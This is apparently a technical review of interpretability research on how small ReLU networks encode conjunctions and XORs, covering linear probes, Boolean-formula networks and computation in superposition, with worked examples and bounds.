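Van Meegen and Sompolinsky studied very wide networks by sampling weights at random instead of following gradient descent. Among weights that fit the training data, this method favours smaller ones. Linear units led to analog coding, sigmoid units to redundant coding and ReLU units to sparse coding, although the similarity matrices looked much alike. In one example with 500 units, plotting only the 20 most active ReLU units was enough to show the code.

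A unit in these networks can also respond to more than one class. In a sigmoid network trained on three classes, the output weights took only a few distinct values, which divided the units into groups. One group was active for the first two classes and inactive for the third.

The difference may arise because a sigmoid unit's activity never exceeds 1, whereas a ReLU unit's activity can grow until the unit carries a class by itself. But ReLU does not always lead to few active units. In the 25-cluster experiment of Abedsoltan and colleagues, 95% of the ReLU units were active, compared with 11% of the GELU units. The two studies used different tasks, training procedures and definitions of an active unit. Together they support the claim that the activation function affects how many units carry a class, but not a fixed ranking of activation functions.

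### Reading XOR from random units

Both scores require knowing the relevant directions in advance, which researchers do on synthetic tasks but usually not elsewhere. A common alternative is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a layer's activity. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives Alain and Bengio's probes from 2017 as an early example. Probes measure what a linear readout can extract, so they can succeed even if no unit is dedicated to the property being predicted.

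XOR shows this with a single arbitrary unit. Let the inputs a and b be 0 or 1, and let the unit be

h = ReLU(0.7a + 0.4b − 0.5)

Its activity is 0.2 at (1,0), 0.6 at (1,1) and 0 at the other two points. Nothing about these weights suggests XOR. But a probe that has access to a, b and h can compute 2a + b − 5h, which is exactly XOR:

| a, b | h | 2a + b − 5h |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
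| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

The same trick works with any unit whose activities at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to a different total than its activities at (1,0) and (0,1). Many random ReLU units meet this condition, because the unit only has to bend unevenly somewhere between the four points.

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) states that a linear probe can recover a broad class of input properties from a layer of suitable random features, even though the layer has learned nothing about those properties. With enough features, the error can be made as small as desired. The result holds in the limit of many features, and experiments are needed to determine whether it already applies at the usual sizes, between a hundred and a few thousand features.

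### XORs in language models

This problem arose in a debate about large language models. Rohin Shah had claimed that if probes can read two features a and b from a model, they can also read a XOR b, even where the model has no obvious use for it. Marks (2024) ran experiments to refute this claim in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, but the results supported it.

The claim affects how much researchers can trust a probe. If a researcher trains a probe to detect a on data in which b is always off, the probe may learn either a or a XOR b, because the two are identical on those data. When b is on, they give opposite answers.

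The baseline for an XOR probe is 75% accuracy when the four combinations of a and b are equally common, because a probe that computes only "a or b" agrees with XOR on three of them. One commenter found that probes on Pythia-70m, a small language model, beat 75% only at the last layer and at step 16,000 of training. Another, using a different model, got above 90% on each of two features but at most 75% on their XOR, and stressed that this result was preliminary.

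Small data sets can also make probe results misleading. One of Marks's tests trained probes on about 2,400 statements, each described by 5,120 activity values. A linear probe with more values than examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones. Some probes scored below 50% on the held-out 20% of statements, which Marks attributed to chance patterns in the training statements that reversed in the held-out ones. Marks later repeated the probing with 10,000 inputs and also probed a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Only accuracy above that of the probes on the shuffled copy can be attributed to the model's training.

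The comments offered two kinds of explanation for why XORs are readable. The first is that they are incidental. One commenter passed vectors of +1s and −1s through ten random ReLU layers and found that XORs became readable when the features were somewhat duplicated. Another suggested that a model represents a slightly differently when b is present, and that a probe can detect the difference if it is systematic. The second explanation is that XORs are useful. Early layers may compute many combinations of features because later layers will need some of them. Both explanations could be partly true.

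*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers a reason why probes might still generalise. It analyses a small trained network from which probes can read both a single feature and an XOR. The readout weights have a length of about 16.3 for the XOR and 6.8 for the feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the feature when both fit the data. The same is true of the random unit above, where reading a alone takes a weight of 1 and reading the XOR takes weights with a combined length of 5.5.

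None of these explanations requires a unit that is active on exactly one combination of a and b. A probe's weights give a better indication, because they show whether the readout relies on one unit or many. Showing that the model itself uses the information requires a further test, such as changing the activity and observing the output. Shared units can still be readable, since *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) extracts features from the weights of a trained network that represents each feature with several units.

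### Building networks from readable gates

Another approach avoids interpreting the network after training. Ghoukasian and Kratsios developed MACCHIATO, a method that learns a Boolean formula from examples and then converts it into a ReLU network, without using gradient descent in either step.

The learning step works in stages:

1. For each input, it finds pairs of training examples that differ only in that input, and calculates how often flipping the input changes the label.
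2. It selects the few inputs with the largest effect and tabulates the most common label for each combination of their values.
3. A standard logic program, Espresso, turns this table into a compact DNF.
4. It marks the examples that the current formula gets wrong and repeats the process with these marks as labels. XOR combines the new DNF with the formula so far, so the correction flips the answers it identifies as errors.

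The conversion step gives each part of the formula its own small group of units. The first layer computes each input and its negation, the second the terms, the third the OR of the terms in each stage, and the last two the XOR of the stages. For binary inputs z_1 to z_r with sum s, the AND of a term is

ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)

On binary inputs s never exceeds r, so the second unit is always inactive and the first is the AND unit described earlier. A researcher can therefore look up the function of every group of units. Ghoukasian and Kratsios do not claim that each unit has its own meaning, and the individual XOR units have no separate meanings because they all take the same sum as input.

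The method comes with two separate guarantees. The network gives exactly the same output as the formula on every binary input. Whether the formula matches the true rule is a statistical question, for which they prove the following bound on the error:

error ≤ C √(m (2^S + S log(eB/S) + log(m/δ)) / T)

B is the number of inputs, m the maximum number of stages, S the number of inputs that each stage's errors depend on, T the number of training examples and δ the allowed probability of failure. The constant C is unspecified. The bound assumes that each stage uses fresh examples and that the important inputs stand out enough for the method to identify them.

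In one experiment, the label was a random function of 8 out of 15 inputs, with up to 20 stages. If C is 1 and δ is 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would take about 550,000 examples, although there are only 32,768 possible inputs. In practice, 1,000 examples were enough for 99.3% accuracy.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios compared the method with ReLU networks of the same depth and hidden width, trained with Adam. In each of these four settings, the label is a random function of eight inputs.

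| Inputs | Training examples | Inputs per stage | Accuracy, converted formula | Accuracy, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1,000 | 8 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 12 | 500 | 6 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 6 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 23 | 4,000 | 6 | 60.7% | 93.2% |

The converted formula won in four of the eleven settings. It did best when one stage could cover all the relevant inputs, as in the first row. In the last row, there are only 4,000 examples for 8.4 million possible input combinations, so for any given input, the training set contains on average about one pair of examples that differ in that input alone. This gives the method almost no evidence for identifying the relevant inputs.

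The converted network is also no longer guaranteed to be readable after further training by gradient descent, because the updates need not preserve the gates. The method therefore does not help to interpret a network that gradient descent has already trained. It applies only to tasks with binary inputs and a yes-or-no answer, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios leave open what could replace the gates for real-valued targets.

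## Computing more conjunctions than there are hidden units

Ghoukasian and Kratsios build networks from a formula, giving every gate its own group of units. A layer cannot do this when there are more conjunctions than units, and 100 inputs already form 4,950 pairs. It can still compute all the conjunctions approximately if only a few inputs are on at a time, because conjunctions that rarely hold together can share units. Researchers call this sharing superposition when it lets a layer represent or compute more features than it has units.

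The idea that a conjunction does not need its own hidden unit is old. In *Intersecting regions*, Wiles and Ollila (1992) analysed networks that had to bind features in a visual scene, a task in which the number of valid scenes grows combinatorially. The networks represented conjunctions of features by the intersections of neighbouring regions in the space of hidden activities. Such a region depends on the activity of the whole layer, so no single unit needs to represent the conjunction.

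### The universal-AND problem

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) turns the question into a precise task. A single layer of d ReLU units receives m inputs, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them on at once. For each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, some weighted sum of the d activities, plus a constant, must be within ε of the pair's AND for every allowed combination of inputs. If ε is below ½, applying a threshold at ½ to the result gives the exact AND.

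The tolerance ε matters when later layers have to use the result. Hänni and colleagues show that even if hyperplanes separate the "on" and "off" cases of each of two features, there may be no ReLU layer that makes their AND linearly separable. This happens when examples lie arbitrarily close to the hyperplanes. A fixed gap between "on" and "off" prevents the problem.

The dedicated solution computes the AND of each pair of inputs b_i and b_j with its own unit, ReLU(b_i + b_j − 1). It needs 4,950 units for m = 100 inputs and 499,500 for m = 1,000. It is exact for any number of active inputs, but wasteful when few are active. If three of 100 inputs are active, only three units are nonzero and the other 4,947 output zero.

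### Units that read random subsets

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each unit to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1 and a bias of −1. The unit outputs the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on, so it is active whenever any two or more of them are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages the units whose subsets contain both inputs.

A small case with hand-picked subsets shows how this works. Ten units read three of six inputs each:

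{1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,5}, {1,4,6}, {1,5,6}, {2,3,6}, {2,4,5}, {2,5,6}, {3,4,5}, {3,4,6}

Six inputs form 15 pairs, and each pair appears in exactly two of the subsets. The readout for "1 and 2" is the average of the first two units.

| Inputs that are on | Unit {1,2,3} | Unit {1,2,4} | Readout for "1 and 2" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
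| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With at most two active inputs, the readout is 1 for every true pair and 0 or 0.5 for every false pair, so a threshold at 0.75 computes all 15 ANDs correctly with ten units. In the fourth row, a third active input raises the readout for a true pair from 1 to 1.5. In the last row, inputs 3 and 4 each combine with input 1 to switch on one of the two units, so the readout for the false pair is 1. The readouts therefore fail with three active inputs. Every error is an overestimate, because an extra active input never lowers a unit's activity.

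Larger layers reduce the error. If each unit includes each input with probability p, a pair of inputs shares about p²d units, and a third input appears in about a fraction p of them. When at least one input of the pair is on, an active third input adds 1 to each of the shared units it appears in, which raises the readout by about p. When neither is on, an error occurs only if two other active inputs appear in the same unit, which has probability about p².

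Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 10,000 units, and each unit reads each input with probability p = 0.1. Each unit then reads about 100 inputs, and each pair of inputs shares about 100 units. A third active input raises a pair's readout by 0.10 on average, with a typical spread of 0.03 between pairs. The layer computes 499,500 ANDs, about 50 per unit. But the error grows with the number of active inputs. With six active, the readout for a pair with only one input on is about 0.5 instead of 0, so a threshold at ½ no longer works.

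### How wide the layer has to be

The same reasoning shows why the width d hardly depends on the number of inputs m. To keep the error below ε, p must be about ε/s, and p²d must stay large enough that every pair has enough units to average over. For a fixed s, d must therefore grow as 1/ε², while m affects only how many units each pair needs to make failures unlikely. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d and prove that a width of order (log m)^8/ε² is enough.

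The bound is asymptotic, and the logarithm is raised to a high power. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that (log m)^8 is about 25 billion for a million inputs, using logarithms to base 2. If the unspecified constant is 1 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives fewer units than the dedicated solution only beyond about three million inputs. Smaller layers may need far fewer units than the formula gives, since the proof has to cover every pair and every allowed input at once.

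Several extensions use the same design:

- **Inputs that are themselves in superposition.** Suppose m features arrive as nearly perpendicular directions in a space with fewer than m dimensions. The layer's input weights can first recover each feature approximately, then sum random subsets as before. The width needed is then of order √m/ε², ignoring logarithms.
- **Larger conjunctions.** For ANDs of n inputs, the bias becomes −(n − 1), and each unit must read a larger share of the inputs so that every group of n still shares some units.
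- **Several layers.** Errors would build up from layer to layer, so Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that clean up the features. With a fixed number of active features, a width of about m^(2/3) is then enough to imitate a circuit of m gates per layer. Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

A layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases also works if it is wide enough. To read out the conjunction of two inputs, one adds the activities of the units whose weights from those inputs have the same sign and subtracts the activities of the others. If only one of the two inputs is on, a unit's activity does not depend on the sign of its weight from the other, so the contributions cancel on average. If both are on, the two weights reinforce each other in the added units and partly cancel in the subtracted ones. With weights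 of standard deviation 1 and no other inputs on, the signed activity averages 0.23 per unit, which can be rescaled to 1.

Hänni and colleagues offer this as evidence that trained networks might contain such circuits, and as a possible explanation for the readable XORs that Marks found in language models. The other results show only that suitable weights exist for binary features when few are on at once, not that gradient descent reaches those weights.

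### What a network must store to compute chosen ANDs

The limits on superposition are stricter for computing features than for storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound by counting the functions that one architecture must be able to compute.

Suppose a network must output m' particular ANDs, and its parameters determine which of the m'! possible orders they appear in. Anyone who has the parameters can recover the order by switching on the two inputs of each pair in turn and seeing which output responds. The parameters must therefore encode the order, which takes at least log₂(m'!) bits for almost all orders. For 4,950 ANDs that is about 53,600 bits, or 6,700 eight-bit weights, which is about an 82 by 82 matrix.

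In general, the number of bits grows as m' log m', where m' is the number of features computed. A network with a fixed number of layers, n units in each and a fixed number of bits per weight has on the order of n² bits, so n must be at least of order √(m' log m'). Therefore n units can compute at most on the order of n²/log n chosen features, although n numbers can store which of exponentially many sparse features are on. The bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of these test inputs, provided that fraction is below one half.

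The layer of Hänni and colleagues can be narrower than this bound because the two results concern different tasks, as Shi and colleagues explain. Its width grows only as a power of log m, while √m' grows in proportion to m. Computing all pairs is one fixed function, so the layer's parameters do not have to specify which pairs to compute. The readout weights, which do not count toward the width, determine which AND is read. Adler and Shavit instead require the network to receive compressed inputs and produce the chosen outputs in compressed form.

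Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their bound, using about √m' log m' units per layer to compute any list of m' ANDs exactly when at most two inputs are on. Because the outputs are exact, such networks can be chained without errors building up. The method depends on how many outputs each input affects. When every input affects few outputs, each AND has its own small set of units, which receives both of its inputs and overlaps with the sets for other ANDs. They also show that superposition does not help when ORs replace ANDs and some inputs affect very many outputs.

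### What training finds on the all-pairs task

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas trained a network on universal AND, with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and exactly three inputs on at a time. A trained linear layer read out one value for each pair of inputs. Only three pairs then have both inputs on, while 291 have one on and 4,656 have none. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three cases counted equally, which stopped the network from doing well by outputting "no" for every pair. Training also used weight decay.

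Every unit in the trained network had a nonzero weight for every input, unlike in the random-subset design. Each of a unit's weights took one of two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, so they averaged roughly zero. There was no visible pattern in which inputs got which value.

For any pair of inputs, this splits the units into four classes by their weights on the two inputs. The table shows each class's activity for a bias of 0.05 when no other input is on.

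| Weights on the pair | Share of units | Neither on | First on | Second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows, subtracting the two middle ones and multiplying the result by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The network's learned readout weights are close to this combination. They are larger for units in the smallest class, since fewer units have to supply the same total. Other combinations of the four classes give any other function of two inputs, including XOR.

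A single unit carries little information about a pair, because an active third input shifts the unit's weighted sum by 0.1 or −0.25, as much as each input of the pair does. The readout works because it averages over hundreds of units, and these shifts mostly cancel. Every unit contributes to every output. Newgas found the same design at almost all widths, with more noise in narrower layers. Even with 4,950 units, the network did not give each AND its own unit.

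Weight decay may explain this last result, because it amounts to a penalty on the units' total size. Each dedicated AND unit has size √2, for a total of about 7,000 over all pairs. The dense design totals about 4,000 at any width, using Newgas's typical input weights and estimate of the readout weights. The comparison is rough, and the dense design is also less accurate, but it shows that a penalty on weights need not favour dedicated units when the network has thousands of outputs.

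Performance depends on how many inputs are active. Newgas found that training increasingly ended in degenerate solutions once about ten of the 100 inputs were active, especially when there were no more units than inputs. Some networks learned to output roughly 0.4(b_i + b_j), which gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for zero, one and two active inputs. Of all multiples of that sum, 0.4 has the smallest squared error when the three cases count equally, so these networks had reverted to the best additive rule. In other networks, the hidden weights stayed near their starting values and only the readout adapted. With 50 active inputs and 100 units, the two-valued pattern had disappeared.

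### Why the trained circuit is dense

Newgas explains the preference for dense weights by estimating how much noise remains after averaging. Units in the dense design are noisier than those in the random-subset design of Hänni and colleagues, but each readout averages over many more of them. The variance of a readout is of order s²/d for the dense design and s/(√d (log m)²) for the random-subset design, so the dense design has less noise when s is small compared with √d/(log m)².

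This probably doesn't explain the trained network, because the comparison only holds for very large layers. For 100 inputs and 1,000 units, the formula for p gives 0.67, so the random-subset design would not be sparse. If p is set to 0.1 and the constants are kept, Newgas's formulas give that design a variance of 0.027 and the dense design 0.094, each multiplied by the same unknown factor for the effect of the ReLU. By this estimate the sparse design has less noise, but the estimate leaves out the sparse design's systematic error, which is about 0.2 when one input of the pair and two others are on. Newgas also notes that several of the approximations are unproven.

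The hidden layer may not need to learn much, which fits the theorem about random Gaussian weights. When Newgas froze the hidden layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. Two-valued weights lowered the loss by only a constant factor, and Newgas does not expect weights to be distributed so cleanly outside toy models.

A different task led to sparser codes. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network with 50 units that has to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs, few of which are active. Shi and colleagues recount that when the network was trained with the usual squared error, it computed half of the outputs and ignored the rest. When it was trained with the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it spread the error over all 100 outputs.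 Each input then used five to seven units, and each unit was shared by 10 to 12 inputs. In every pair of inputs tested, moving one input's activity pattern onto the other's units made the other's output respond instead.

The learned code resembles the random subsets that Hänni and colleagues use, but the task has no ANDs, and the outputs were on average only 81% of the correct size. An earlier network seemed to compute more functions than it had units on a similar task. According to Shi and colleagues, later experiments showed that its advantage came from an unintended linear component in the target and disappeared without it. A low loss alone therefore does not show that a network is computing in superposition.

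### Inputs that share a code

Adler and Shavit's method for inputs that affect few outputs suggests a pattern to look for in trained weights. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit call it feature channel coding in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*. Each conjunction has a code, which is a set of units on which all of its inputs have positive weights. Each unit in the code computes a version of the AND, and the output adds them up. Different conjunctions have different codes, which may overlap. In the random-subset design, each input instead has its own set of units, and a pair uses the units that the two sets share.

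A network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output was trained on the OR of eight ANDs, each taking a separate pair of inputs. Half of the 30,000 training examples were true, and each example had between two and six inputs on. The raw weight matrix looked disordered. When the columns were reordered to put paired inputs side by side, and only the units with positive output weights were kept, the two columns of each pair were nearly identical. Every one of these units also had a clearly negative bias.

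Three of the codes were:

| Conjunction | Units with positive weights on both inputs |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Unit 6 belongs to all three codes, and unit 4 responds to four different conjunctions. Inputs 3 and 4, which are not one of the eight pairs, share only units 0 and 4. With weights of 1 and biases of −1, the shared units would contribute 2 to the output when inputs 3 and 4 are on, compared with 6 when inputs 3 and 11 are on. The network can therefore distinguish the two cases, although no single unit in the code can.

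Units with negative output weights reduce the remaining interference. In these units, the two inputs of a conjunction tend to have weights of opposite sign, which largely cancel when both inputs are on. When only one is on, the unit may become active and push the output towards "false". Unit 3, for example, has positive weights on inputs 3 and 4, so it offsets the false signal from units 0 and 4. Its weights on inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs, so it hardly disturbs the true conjunction.

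The network had 16 units for eight conjunctions, enough to give each its own, so a shortage of units did not force the overlap. In the context tasks of Jarvis and colleagues, learning speed caused sharing even though there were enough units. Another possible reason, which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suggest but have not proved, is that the task has many more solutions with overlapping codes than with one unit per conjunction, so gradient descent is more likely to find an overlapping one.

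The pairs can be recovered from the hidden weights alone by matching each input with the one whose weights, in absolute value, correlate most strongly with its own. Across ten random formulas for each network size, this identified almost all pairs correctly, provided that the network had seen enough examples to generalise.

### When codes no longer fit

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit tested how many conjunctions a network can handle by training networks with 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on longer formulas. Each formula was an OR of between 2 and 64 terms, and each term was an AND of four out of 32 inputs. Half of the 20,000 training examples satisfied a term. The other half had three of a term's four inputs on, plus a few other inputs. They averaged the results over ten random formulas.

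In networks with four inputs per term, training error began to build up when the number of terms reached about the number of hidden units. These networks therefore did not compute more conjunctions than they had units, even though their codes overlapped. Networks with two inputs per term could handle many more terms. In the four-input networks, the number of codes per term predicted when error would build up. With four terms and 64 units, each term had on average 14 codes, meaning units with a positive output weight and positive weights on all four inputs. This average fell as terms were added, and at all three widths error began to build up once it dropped to between 1.5 and 2.

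Counting the available positive weights explains where that happens. About half of the hidden units have positive output weights, and about half of their input weights are positive. With j units and 32 inputs, that leaves roughly 8j positive weights for codes. Each unit in a term's code uses four of them, so k terms have room for about 2j/k units each, or about two when there are as many terms as units. Making more of a unit's weights positive would add room, but the unit would then respond to four inputs from different terms as strongly as to four from the same term.

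The count is only an estimate because it ignores weights that serve several terms. If all the input signs are random, a term's four inputs all have positive weights in one of every 16 units on average. If half of the units also have positive output weights, chance gives j/32 matches per term, however many terms there are. The estimate falls to this chance level at 64 terms and would drop below it with more. The trained networks stayed above chance in the range tested. With 64 terms, they had about twice as many matches as random weights in the smallest networks and about 1.7 times as many with 128 units.

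Adler, Alistarh and Shavit measured how much the codes of different terms overlapped and found no sign that this interference stopped the networks from learning. Error rose with the number of terms that had no code.

The signs of the weights also changed as terms were added. With few terms, units with negative output weights often had three negative weights and one positive weight on a term's inputs, plus a positive bias. With weights of −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1, such a unit returns 0 when all four inputs are on, and 1 when the input with the positive weight and two others are on, so it can detect terms that are nearly satisfied. With more terms, a pattern of two positive and two negative weights became the most common.

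In a network with 32 units and four terms, the codes with four positive weights formed within the first two passes through the data, while the training error was still high. The error fell to zero only later, as the units with negative output weights switched from two positive weights per term to one. This task therefore required units that detect false examples, although their weights do not look like ANDs.

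Negative biases also became rarer as the number of terms grew. With few terms, almost every unit with a positive output weight had a negative bias, as an AND unit should. From about 15 to 20 terms, more and more of these units had positive biases, at all three widths. This shift began after the error started to rise in networks with 16 hidden units, but before it rose in those with 32 and 64, so negative biases were helpful but not necessary. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit suggest that units with three positive weights and one negative weight on a term partly replaced negative biases, since such units became more common than chance at about the same point. A search for negative biases would therefore find most of the units that take part in conjunctions when the formula is short, but miss many of them when it is long.
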